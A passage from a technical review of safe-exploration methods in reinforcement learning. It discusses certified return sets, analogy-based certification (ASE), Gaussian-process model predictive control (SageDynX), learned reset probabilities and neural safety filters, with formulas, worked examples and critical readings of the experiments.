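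They found that too large a constant can severely limit exploration. In a simulated system with a position and a speed, the true constant is 1.73. With the constant set to 1.73 or 1.90, the agent eventually explored the whole of the largest safe region, but with 2.00 it explored only 1.08 per cent of it. Yang and colleagues suggest starting from an overestimate and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. But the agent cannot judge from its progress when to stop lowering the constant, because a constant that is too low also makes the certified region grow.

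The agent's initial knowledge matters just as much. The agent explored 0.04 per cent of the safe region when it knew the exact dynamics only at the resting state, and the whole region when it knew them for a few small actions within two units of rest. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how to get from any state in the home set to any other. They note that it would also be enough for every home state to have some action that is certainly safe, even if its exact outcome is unknown, but exploration may then be slower.

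The method also scales poorly with the number of dimensions. The computing time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the number of states is exponential in the dimension. With 100 sampled values per dimension, a line needs 100 states, while a system described by six numbers needs a trillion. The edge of the certified set grows exponentially too, and the agent has to explore it by acting, since it certifies only states close to its observations. The two robots used in the tests both moved along a line.

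Finally, the outcome sets are reliable only if there is no noise, because the agent treats one observation as the exact and permanent result of an action. If a gust of wind moved the robot by 0.1 on one attempt, every ball built from that observation would have the wrong centre, and the intersection could exclude the true outcome. Bıyık and colleagues expect an extension to random transitions to lose the deterministic guarantee.

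## Stochastic environments with unknown transitions, 2020

The agent that Bıyık and colleagues designed needs only one observation to learn what an action does in a given state, because its environment is deterministic. Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), which Roderick and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows random transitions. An ASE agent must estimate the unknown transition probabilities from repeated attempts. It can still certify actions it has never taken if they are known to resemble actions it can practise safely.

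Roderick and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. He could not learn on that rope because his first fall would have killed him, but he could practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

### Closed, communicating and safe sets

ASE keeps a list of state-action pairs rather than states. A set $Z$ of pairs is closed if it contains at least one action for every state that any of its pairs can lead to. An agent that starts in a closed set can therefore stay in it by taking only the listed actions. A closed set is communicating if the agent can also get from any state in it to any other with probability one, using only those actions.

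A closed set of state-action pairs doesn't have to contain a way home. For example, if waiting at the bottom of the ditch keeps the robot there, the single pair "ditch, wait" is both closed and communicating.

The agent knows the rewards, and an action counts as dangerous if its reward is negative. The agent starts with a communicating set $Z_0$ of pairs that it knows to be free of danger, and the states of $Z_0$ are its home set. The safe set $Z_{\text{safe}}$ contains every pair $(s,a)$ for which some return policy satisfies

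$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent reaches home without a dangerous action}\mid s,a,\pi_r\big]=1 .$$

A list of permitted pairs is enough here because the required probability is one. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that such a list fails at lower thresholds.

This definition excludes some regions where nothing bad can happen. Suppose a one-way door leads to an island where the agent could live forever without danger. Going through the door would be harmless, but that state-action pair is not in the safe set because the agent could not return.

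One reason to exclude such islands is that the agent is supposed to find a nearly optimal policy. If two one-way doors lead to two harmless islands, only one of which offers any reward, the agent may have no way to tell which door to take. If it chooses wrongly, it loses the reward for good. This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem in which the wrong choice leads somewhere harmless but unrewarding. An agent that can always return can correct its choice and go back to the places where it practises.

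### What the agent has to know

The initial set $Z_0$ gives the agent somewhere to practise. Without it, even the first action might be fatal. Shinde and colleagues assume only that the agent always has some action in their starting set that keeps it safe, which makes the set closed but not necessarily communicating. ASE also requires the set to be communicating, because the agent may have to cross $Z_0$ many times to collect samples in different places.

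Roderick and colleagues also assume that travel within communicating sets takes polynomial time, so the number of steps does not grow exponentially with the size of the environment. Suppose an agent has to cross a row of 20 squares, where each step succeeds with probability 1/2 and a failed step sends it back to the start. The agent is certain to cross eventually, but this takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Without the assumption, the agent would still be safe, but it could spend almost all its time travelling between practice sites.

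The agent must also know a minimum transition probability $\tau$, because otherwise it could never rule out an outcome it has not seen. ASE shares this assumption with other work, and *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* traces it to a 2017 paper by Daca and colleagues.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that some information of this kind is necessary. They fix a policy and ask how many samples it takes to certify that the policy reaches a target with probability one. In their three-state example, the agent moves from the middle state to the target with probability $q$ and otherwise stays put. Until the agent makes this transition, the data look the same as in a model where the middle state is a dead end. An agent starting there needs about 4,600 samples to see the transition with probability 0.99 when $q=0.001$, and 4.6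 million when $q=10^{-6}$. So no sample budget based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the permitted error is enough for every $q$.

Akshay and colleagues can certify return by estimating the expected time to the target, given a known lower bound on transition probabilities. But the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the distance to the target. Their condition for a valid certificate is also stricter than necessary. It failed in three of seven test environments, although the certificate was valid in all seven. ASE needs less information to certify return, because whether return is certain depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability.

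### Analogies

The remaining assumption connects the agent's practice to places it has not visited. An analogy between two state-action pairs has two parts. A function $\alpha$ matches each next state of one pair with a counterpart for the other, and a number $\Delta$ limits how much their probabilities can differ:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s,a,s')-P(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\;\le\;\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big).$$

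For the tightrope, $\alpha$ matches one step forward on the low rope with one step forward on the high rope, and landing on the grass with landing on the street. The two landings have very different consequences, but the analogy compares only their probabilities. If the ropes behave identically, $\Delta=0$. If $\Delta=2$, the largest possible L1 distance, practice on one rope provides no information about the other.

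The agent receives $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ in advance rather than learning them. Unlike the Lipschitz constants of the previous section, they need not depend on physical distance. A designer can specify that two distant patches of ice are similar and that neighbouring patches of ice and sand are not.

### From practice to a certificate

For each pair, the agent computes an L1 radius from its own visits, as in earlier confidence sets. It can also use the samples from any analogous pair, provided it adds $\Delta$ to that pair's radius. ASE uses the smallest radius available:

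$$\hat d(s,a)=\min_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)}\Big[d\big(n(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)+\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)\Big],$$

where $n(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ is the number of visits to the analogous pair. The centre of the confidence set comes from the same pair, after $\alpha$ has translated the outcomes.

Suppose a step on either rope has three possible outcomes (moving forward, wobbling in place or falling), $\tau=0.05$ and the error probability is 0.01. If the walker never falls off the low rope and the ropes are identical, the L1 set excludes a fall from the high rope after 1,280 practice steps. If $\Delta=0.02$, he needs 2,000 steps. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 or more, no amount of practice is enough, because the probability of a fall could be zero on the low rope and 0.05 on the high one.

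More generally, a radius below $\tau$ determines the whole support. Each outcome's probability then lies in an interval of width at most $\hat d$, which cannot contain both zero and a number that is at least $\tau$. So each outcome is either possible in every plausible model or impossible in all of them.

The agent can then search for new safe pairs without knowing the exact probabilities. It takes the pairs whose supports it has determined, leaves out the dangerous ones, and repeatedly removes any pair that fails one of these tests:

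1. The agent can reach the pair from its certified set.
2. From every possible outcome, the agent can get back to the certified set.
3. Every possible outcome has at least one permitted action, so the agent never has to leave the list.

The remaining pairs join the certified set. One return policy works for all of them in every plausible model, because those models have the same supports along the way back.

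A return action may fail as long as the agent can keep trying and each attempt has a chance of bringing it closer to home, as in the graph algorithm of Asadi and colleagues.

### Choosing what to practise

Using these rules to enlarge the safe set in every direction might mostly add pairs that are useless for the agent's task, so ASE starts from an optimistic plan. This plan is the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible model, and it may use pairs that the agent has not yet certified.

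If the agent has certified every pair that the plan may use, it follows the plan. Otherwise, it identifies the uncertified pairs it needs, including those needed for a return, then goes to analogous pairs in the certified set and collects samples. If it can then certify the missing pairs, it can follow the plan. If it has collected all the useful samples and still cannot certify a pair, ASE excludes that pair and makes a new plan.

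Optimism determines only where the agent practises. Mistaken optimism wastes time, but it cannot make the agent take an uncertified action. Shinde and colleagues similarly use an exploration algorithm with no safety guarantee to suggest destinations, while a separate safety test determines where the agent may go.

### Safety over the whole run

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ASE agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a limit on the risk of each decision, because those risks can add up over many decisions.

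The proof works because ASE stops updating a pair's estimate after $m$ samples. The agent therefore uses a finite number of confidence sets, and its certificates are correct if every set contains the true transition probabilities. With 1,000 pairs and 10,000 samples each, there are ten million sets, so dividing a total error probability of 0.01 equally among them gives each one in a billion. The L1 radius depends on the error probability only through its logarithm, so with ten possible next states it is only about 55 per cent larger than for a single set with an error probability of 0.01.

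The second part of the guarantee concerns reward. On all but a polynomial number of steps, the agent's expected discounted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy confined to $Z_{\text{safe}}$ could achieve from the same state. The required number of samples per pair is

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{|S|}{\tilde\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\tilde\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|}{\tilde\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \tilde\varepsilon=\min\!\left(\tau,\;\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\;\frac{1}{H^2}\right),$$

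and the number of suboptimal steps is at most of order

$$\frac{H\,m\,|S||A|}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac1\delta .$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H$ is a planning horizon that grows with the travel time and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

These bounds are polynomial but very large. For 149 states and $H=50$, the term $|S|/\tilde\varepsilon^2$ is at least 900 million samples per pair, before any constant factor. The theorem is useful for showing that the number of samples required does not grow exponentially, but it should not be used to plan experiments.

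Plaut and colleagues object that a guarantee can be empty if it compares the agent only with policies that start from the same state. The comparison is meaningful for ASE, however. As long as its certificates are correct, the agent can always return home and so reach any part of the safe set that is reachable from home, which means it never loses access to the best safe policy.

### Islands and platforms

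In the first experiment, the agent starts on an island of 7 by 7 squares. A one-square-wide strip of dangerous squares separates it from a 5 by 5 island on each side, and one of these outer islands holds the goal. The agent can step one square or jump two in any of four directions. With probability 0.6, it slips and lands one square to the left or right of its target.

Suppose the islands are centred on one another. The agent can practise jumping north and south in the interior of its own central island, where slipping does no harm, and learn that each jump has three possible landing squares. From the middle three squares of the northern shore, all three landing squares lie on the next island, and a jump back from any of them lands on the central island. The agent can therefore certify the crossing and the return together. It never certifies jumps from the corners of the shore, because it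 might slip into danger.

The second experiment is a platform game in which the state consists of the agent's position and velocity. Jumps are always high on concrete and always low on sand, while on ice each jump is equally likely to be high or low. The first of the three islands has all three surfaces, and the other two are concrete. The agent can cross the gaps between islands only by jumping from concrete.

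ASE and the other safe methods never entered an unsafe state in either experiment. The unconstrained learners did so repeatedly, which was possible only because the simulation restarts after a failure. Strehl and Littman's interval-estimation method entered an average of 85 unsafe states on the islands and 83 in the platform game. R-max entered 5,016 and 542, and an ε-greedy learner, which sometimes picks a random action instead of the one that looks best, entered 915 and 768.

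Roderick and colleagues report that ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than the other safe methods, which included versions of R-max and ε-greedy restricted to certified actions. This comparison is more informative than the zero failure counts, because every safe method had a correct initial set and correct analogies, and the theory already predicts that such methods will rarely or never fail. The difference in suboptimal actions shows the benefit of practising only what the task requires.

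### How much the analogies give away

Roderick and colleagues argue that near-optimal behaviour requires some assumption of this kind because, as Yang and colleagues also point out, something has to connect the agent's data to what happens outside its safe region. Without such an assumption, an agent can stay safe by never leaving $Z_0$, but if the best reward lies outside, it must give up that reward or take a risk.

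The argument is sound, but it does not show that a designer can supply analogies as good as those in the experiments. On the islands, the agent knew that an action has the same effect in any two places within five squares of each other. Chained from square to square, these equalities imply that each action works the same way everywhere. The 149 squares and eight actions make 1,192 pairs, but only eight unknown distributions. The agent still had to estimate these distributions and work out which crossings allowed a return. It did not have to discover where its experience applied, which may be the hardest part of the problem on real terrain.

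In the platform game, the agent correctly treated jumps from the same surface as alike and jumps from different surfaces as possibly different. If it had treated all surfaces as the same, it could have practised on concrete and certified both the crossing to the next island and the return. If that island had been covered in ice, half the jumps back could then have fallen short, even though every sample the agent had collected was accurate.

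The agent could detect some false analogies before leaving home. If it practises on two surfaces that are supposed to be identical and the results differ by more than the two radii combined, the analogy is probably wrong. But it cannot test an analogy between the ground at home and the ground on the far island without going there. Engineers may have good independent reasons to believe such an analogy, for example that both surfaces are the same material, but for natural terrain they would often be guessing.

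A bound that loosens gradually with distance is easier to defend than exact equality. Plaut and colleagues assume that what an agent learns in one state becomes less reliable in less similar states. They point out that a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalise in some way. In their model, the agent transfers knowledge of which action a human mentor would choose, whereas ASE transfers knowledge of what an action does. The weaker assumption leads to a weaker guarantee, since their bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for states described by $n$ numbers. To halve the bound on average regret per step, the agent needs 16 times as many steps when $n=1$ and about 4.2 million times as many when $n=10$.

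Smoothness can also replace a list of analogies. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent explores unknown random dynamics, but it already has a safe policy and knows a limit on how complicated the underlying function can be. The agent is reset to a new initial state after each episode, so it does not have to return on its own.

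## Return under every plausible continuous dynamics, up to 2026

ASE estimates a separate outcome distribution for every state and action, so it needs a finite list of both. A drone's position, tilt and speed vary continuously, so no such list exists. Control engineers describe such a machine by a function $f$, which they call its dynamics:

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+\eta_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $\eta_k$ is noise. If we know how large the noise can be, the only remaining uncertainty is about $f$, so the plausible set is a set of functions.

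### Bands around an unknown function

A Gaussian process can represent what the agent knows about $f$. For every state and action $z=(x,u)$, it gives a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$. A kernel $k(z,z')$ specifies how closely the values of $f$ at two points are related. If $k(z,z)=1$ and the agent has made one measurement, at $z_1$, with noise of standard deviation $s$, then

$$\sigma^2(z)=1-\frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{1+s^2}.$$

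Suppose $k=e^{-d^2/2}$ for points a distance $d$ apart, and $s=0.1$. Before the measurement, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere. Afterwards it is 0.10 at $z_1$, 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.99 at a distance of 2.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, turn these numbers into a confidence band. With high probability, $f$ lies within $\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(z)$ of the mean at every $z$, where

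$$\sqrt\beta=B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/s^2)+2\ln(n_x/\delta)}.$$

$K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. $B$ is a known bound on the norm of $f$, which measures how large and how wiggly $f$ is. In the example above, with one state variable, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the band extends about 4.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 1.41 in the SafeMDP experiments.

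The dynamics set after $n$ updates contains every function that lies inside all the bands so far:

$$F_n=\{\,f:\ |f_i(z)-\mu_{m,i}(z)|\le\sqrt{\beta_{m,i}}\;\sigma_{m,i}(z)\ \text{ for all } z,\ \text{all } i \text{ and all } m\le n\,\},$$

where $i$ runs over the state variables. Because $F_n$ can only shrink, old certificates stay valid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics belong to every $F_n$ at once. $F_n$ is also rectangular, since each band limits $f$ separately at every state and action. It therefore includes jagged functions that the assumed smoothness rules out, which makes it larger than necessary.

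### Plans that end in a safe region

Engineers could use such bands in model predictive control before anyone could guarantee exploration. In this method, a controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. A cautious version computes every state the machine could reach under any plausible model. It accepts a plan only if all of these states respect the constraints and the plan ends in a region known to be safe. If the controller later fails to find a new plan, it can complete the old one. Koller and colleagues used Gaussian processes in this way in 2018.

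This keeps the machine safe, but so would a controller that never leaves the safe region. Prajapat and colleagues point out that such methods generally do not guarantee that the agent learns the dynamics accurately. To get that guarantee, they compare two sets of policies.

- A *pessimistic* policy keeps the machine within its constraints for $H$ steps and ends in the safe set under every $f$ in $F_n$, whatever the noise does.
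- An *optimistic* policy has to do this under only one $f$ in $F_n$, though it must keep a margin $\epsilon$ from every limit.

The safe set serves as the home set. A pessimistic policy guarantees that the machine gets home by a deadline and breaks no constraint on the way, which is stronger than almost-sure return. This guarantee is possible only because Prajapat and colleagues assume a known bound on the noise. The bound excludes rare gusts that no number of calm flights could rule out. The minimum transition probability serves a similar purpose in ASE.

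Suppose a cart stands at position 0 between walls at −3 and 3 metres, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. A push of size $u$ moves the cart by $gu$, where the agent knows only that $g$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and may differ from place to place. The agent wants to make one push outwards and return. Pushing back by the cart's current distance from 0 at least halves that distance for any possible $g$, so two such pushes return the cart to the safe set from anywhere between the walls. The outward push, however, can drive the cart into a wall. A push of up to 2 is safe for every possible $g$, so a pessimistic policy allows it. If $g$ is actually 1 everywhere, pushes of up to 3 are safe. Without the margin, an optimistic policy may push as hard as 6, since the cart would only just reach the wall if $g$ were 0.5.

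As the agent learns, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks. As long as the true dynamics are in $F_n$, the set of truly safe policies contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set.

### Why a safe plan always provides information

SafeMDP's agent could choose a state to measure and go there. An agent that does not know the dynamics may miss the state it aims for, but Prajapat and colleagues show that it still learns something.

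Suppose the cart's agent wants to measure the ground at 2.5 metres, where the band is wide. It applies a push of 2, which is safe and would take the cart to 2.5 if $g$ were 1.25. If the cart gets there, the agent measures the ground. If the cart stops at 1.4 instead, the agent learns that $g$ was 0.7 where the cart started.

Let $w(z)=2\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(z)$ be the width of the band at a state-action pair $z$. The agent looks for a pessimistic policy that would, under at least one model in $F_n$, reach a pair where the width is at least $\epsilon_d$. The claim is that the agent, following this policy, will pass through some pair where the width is at least $\epsilon_c$, with $\epsilon_c < \epsilon_d$.

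Suppose this were false, so that the width stayed below $\epsilon_c$ wherever the machine actually went. Let $e_h$ be the distance between the predicted and the actual state after $h$ steps, and let $\bar\eta$ be the largest possible noise. Two constants limit how fast things can change: $L$ for the dynamics under the policy, and $L_w$ for the width. Then

$$e_{h+1}\le(L+L_w)\,e_h+\epsilon_c+\bar\eta,$$

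and therefore

$$e_h\le\Lambda\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta),\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^j.$$

So the machine stays close to the predicted path. When the prediction reaches the informative point, the width where the machine actually is must be at least $\epsilon_d-L_w\Lambda(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)$. If we set

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\Lambda\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta),$$

this is at least $\epsilon_c$, which contradicts the assumption.

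This guarantee requires the agent to aim for more uncertainty than it is sure to find. With $L=1$, $L_w=0.1$ and no noise, $\epsilon_d$ is 1.33 times $\epsilon_c$ for a three-step plan and 19 times $\epsilon_c$ for a 31-step plan.

### The exploration theorem

The theorem rests on four assumptions. First, the bound $B$ is correct. Second, the dynamics, the band widths and the policies have known limits on how fast they change. Third, the agent starts in a safe set where one known policy can keep it under every model, and it can steer between any two states in that set in a limited number of steps. Fourth, the product $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, where $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ rounds of measurements could provide about $f$. Common kernels satisfy this last condition on a bounded region.

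With probability at least $1-\delta$, the machine then never breaks a constraint, and exploration ends after at most $n^*$ rounds of $H$ steps. Here $n^*$ is the largest integer $n$ for which

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n\gamma_n}\le\frac{C}{\epsilon_c^2},\qquad C=\frac{8H}{\ln(1+H/s^2)}.$$

Every round adds at least $\epsilon_c^2$ to the total of squared band widths, which cannot exceed $C\beta_n\gamma_n$. Since this limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, exploration has to stop. If $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grew like $\sqrt n$, for example, halving $\epsilon_c$ would multiply the maximum number of rounds by 16.

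When exploration ends, the pessimistic set contains essentially every policy that is safe under the true dynamics with margin $\epsilon$, though the agent may need a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting point within the safe set. The agent must also be able to get from a policy it already knows to be safe to the new one by gradual changes, without passing through unsafe policies. For example, a vehicle might stop before a ditch if it approaches slowly and jump the ditch if it approaches very fast, but fall in at every speed in between. A safe learner would never discover the jump.

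The margin $\epsilon$ can be much larger than $\epsilon_c$. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the length of the plan when $L$ exceeds 1, and this matters even when the constants are small. With $L=1$, $L_w=0.1$, plans of 31 steps and policies that react no faster than the state changes, their formula requires $\epsilon$ to be about 14,000 times $\epsilon_c$, even without noise. Noise of up to 0.001 would require a margin of about 14 units however small $\epsilon_c$ is, which is useless on a track a few units wide. If the machine damps its own errors, so that $L=0.8$, the factor is only about 75. The theorem is therefore informative for well-damped machines or short plans, but for others it proves little more than that exploration ends.

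Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. They say their method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for the squared exponential kernel, which the example above uses. These factors are $(\ln(B/\epsilon))^{n_x/2}$ in the lower bound and $(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2n_x}$ in the upper bound for their method. With six state variables, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the two differ by a factor of about 930,000.

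### Keeping the way home open without using it

An agent that followed this scheme literally would go home after every round and would also explore places that have nothing to do with its task. SageDynX, the second algorithm in the paper, avoids both. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn under its most favourable model.
2. Compute a reward that some pessimistic policy is sure to earn.
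3. If the two are nearly equal, go home and use that pessimistic policy.
4. Otherwise, find a pessimistic policy that would lead to an informative point under some model. Follow it until the machine has passed a point where the band was at least $\epsilon_c$ wide, update $F_n$, and start again from there.

The agent can always go home between rounds, but it does not. Suppose it has a 31-step plan and makes an informative measurement after two steps. The other 29 steps still lead to the safe set under every model in $F_n$, because the update has only removed models. Adding two steps of the policy that keeps the agent in the safe set gives a valid 31-step plan from its current state, so a safe plan always exists even if the planner finds nothing better. If no safe plan from the current state leads to an informative point, the agent completes the old plan, goes home and explores from there.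 Prajapat and colleagues say this typically does not happen in practice.

Every SageDynX plan has to end in the original safe set or an enlargement of it, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm changes its home state when it replans. As with ASE, a single error probability covers the whole run.

The guarantee on reward also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\epsilon_c$. It covers only the reward over a fixed number of steps.

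### Drone, racing car and pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation. A drone had to trace a heart shape in a constant wind without leaving a box, and a car had to follow a reference line around an elliptical track.

| | Drone | Car |
|---|---:|---:|
| State variables | 6 | 4 |
| Control inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Basis functions in the learned model | 21 | 9 |
| Measurements available beforehand | 256 | 64 |
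| Length of a step | 0.1 s | 0.06 s |
| Planning horizon | 31 steps | 31 steps |
| Models sampled for each plan | 15 | 15 |
| Constraint violations | none | none |

Regret here is the accumulated difference in position from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never learned from new data and one that explored the dynamics before starting the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. Some of the second alternative's disadvantage comes from the fixed length of this exploration, during which it could hardly follow the reference. Computing one sequence of control inputs for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half the length of a step.

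In a smaller test, a pendulum had to swing from its hanging position towards a target without hitting a wall or exceeding a speed limit. The agent started with 27 measurements and planned for 50 sampled models. An agent that did not learn avoided high speeds because of its uncertainty and strayed far from the best path. SageDynX gradually came closer to that path.

The drone's safe set consisted of states with little or no velocity, so a plan was acceptable if the drone could slow down almost to rest inside the box. Whether it can also return to its starting point depends on the assumption that it can steer between any two safe states.

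The theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments. A planner cannot check infinitely many functions, so the agent checked each plan against 15 of them. If a plan failed under one plausible model in twenty, 15 random samples would miss all such models 46 per cent of the time. The theory accounts for this with constraints that are tightened according to the number of samples. Prajapat and colleagues omitted the tightening and instead adjusted the number of samples until it gave good coverage. They also planned fixed sequences of inputs, although the theory allows the machine to react to its state. The dynamics of the drone and the car were partly known, because the learner received suitable basis functions and had to estimate only their coefficients. The absence of violations is good evidence that the approach can work with a rough approximation, but it comes from simulations in which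 the designers had chosen the form of the model well.

### Learning the probability of a reset

Turbulence and thermal noise have no sharp upper limit, so certain return often cannot be guaranteed. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore require only a minimum probability of return. Their agent has to finish each run in a reset region, from which some mechanism can put the system back into a fresh starting state. In a simulation this region can be the whole space, but a batch of chemicals can often be reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

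The agent chooses among controls, each a complete plan for a run described by a few numbers. It tries one control many times and estimates two probabilities: that the system is in the safe region at a given time, and that it ends in the reset region. Kernel regression, a method closely related to Gaussian processes, extends these estimates to similar controls and gives each an uncertainty $\sigma$. The agent may use a control for a run of length $T$ only if

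$$\hat r-b_r\,\sigma\ge 1-\xi,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reset probability at time $T$, $b_r$ is a confidence factor and $\xi$ is the tolerated probability of failure. A similar condition with tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to safety at every moment of the run. For example, if $\hat r=0.97$, $b_r=3$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the lower bound is 0.91, and the control passes at $\xi=0.1$. With $\sigma=0.05$ the bound is 0.82, so the control fails at $\xi=0.1$ but would pass at 0.3.

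This is the worst-case standard with a threshold below one, because the probability of return must meet the threshold in every model that the confidence bounds leave plausible. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's average, it lets a cautious user tolerate some noise without accepting models in which return is impossible.

Among the controls that pass, the agent tries the one with the largest uncertainty, and it stops when all uncertainties are below a chosen accuracy. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control it tries meets both requirements and its final estimates are accurate for all the controls it has certified. The guarantee requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of controls grows as the inverse cube of the accuracy, and the bound on the number of runs per control grows as the cube of the number of controls. Halving the error can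 therefore multiply the total number of runs by $2^{12}$, or 4,096. The main advantage of Prajapat and colleagues' theorem is that it establishes how much of the truly safe range the agent eventually certifies, which Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not prove.

Their safety requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the probability of being in the safe region at each moment separately. Suppose every run spends a tenth of its duration outside the region, at times spread evenly over the runs. At any moment 90 per cent of runs are inside, so the control satisfies a tolerance of 0.1, although every run leaves at some point. The requirement would limit the probability of ever leaving only if runs that left could never return.

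### What strict thresholds do to coverage and accuracy

In the experiment, a vehicle moved through a square with sides of 20 units, where turbulence was strongest away from the centre. It flew in one direction and then another, for six time units in all, before a controller steered it back. It had to stay in the square and finish within 2.5 units of the centre. The agent knew one safe control and selected 1,000 more. Brogat-Motte and colleagues set both tolerances to the same value, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and also ran the method without limits.

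The agent tried a wider range of controls as the tolerance rose. A strict threshold slows exploration most when a control's true return probability is only just high enough. To certify a control with a true return probability of 0.92, the agent must reduce its uncertainty to about 0.02 if the required level is 0.9, but only to 0.22 if it is 0.7. Until the agent certifies such borderline controls, it may be unable to reach better ones beyond them.

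The next table gives the mean squared error of the learned probabilities over 1,000 test predictions.

| Tolerated failure | Required probability | Error for safety | Error for reset |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| no limit | none | 0.002 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since always guessing 1/2 would give an error of at most 0.25. Brogat-Motte and colleagues attribute the difference to the test controls coming from the whole range, while a cautious agent had gathered data in only a small part of it. The errors are so large because the regression estimate falls to zero far from the data. An untried control that is in fact almost always safe then has a predicted safety near zero and a squared error near 1. These errors make the agent reject good controls, so it misses opportunities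 but is not put in danger. They also do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only for certified controls.

The tolerances themselves are more worrying for a real machine. At $\xi=0.1$, as many as one run in ten may end outside the reset region. The experiment used 200 simulated paths to estimate the probabilities for one control, but a physical vehicle that failed to return one time in ten would be lost after ten runs on average. The method therefore suits systems that someone can recover with some effort, and the threshold limits how often they have to.

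### A neural model with a limited range of trust

Gaussian processes become hard to use when a machine has many joints and its feet repeatedly strike the ground. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks instead. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, is a version of Dyna, an older design in which an agent practises inside its own learned model. Dyna-SAuR trains seven networks to predict the next state. The networks' predictions tend to agree where there are enough data, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The certain set consists of the states and actions for which this uncertainty is below a chosen level.

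The agent also trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter classifies actions as permitted or forbidden and replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and stays in the certain set, and a penalty of 100 for a step that is unsafe or leaves the certain set, so an action with unpredictable consequences counts as a failure. The agent then acts in the real environment under the filter's control, collects data and trains a better model, which usually expands the certain set.

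Prajapat and colleagues let the agent enter an uncertain region if it can return home from there under every plausible model. Dyna-SAuR is designed to keep the agent out of uncertain regions altogether. It also has no home set. Its filter is meant to keep the agent running without failure, so it would allow the agent to enter a safe region it could never leave, a move that ASE rejects.

Eisele and colleagues prove two things. Their way of encoding the division between permitted and forbidden actions covers every useful division exactly once, which makes the filter easier to learn. They also derive a lower bound on the expected time $T$ to failure from the filter's value $Q$, which is its expected discounted reward:

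$$\mathbb E[T]\ge\log_\gamma\frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}.$$

With their discount of $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100, and a value of 90 implies an expected time of at least 298 steps. This bounds only the average time, so a filter that failed immediately with probability 5 per cent and otherwise never failed would also have a value of 90. The bound also applies to the exact value, but the agent has only a neural network's estimate, learned inside an imperfect model.

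They rely on measurements, not proofs, to support the claims that the real environment behaves like the model in the certain set and that training finds a filter that works. In one run of a task where a cart has to balance a pole and drive to a goal, they compared the first five models' predictions with the simulator. On two slices through the state space, every tested state and action in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01. The model was accurate in a considerably larger region than the certain set, so the uncertainty measure was cautious there. In ten runs of this task, the agent failed at most once per run. It also learned to control a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, and in both tasks it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three methods they compared it with.

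These counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues gathered without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 interactions and the walker 4 million, a hundred times as many as the agent makes between one retraining and the next. The team gave two of the competing methods the same number of interactions before counting failures, so the comparison is reasonable. But training a real walker this way would first require those 4 million interactions, for instance from the logs of an existing controller.

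### Smoothness constants and a safe place to start

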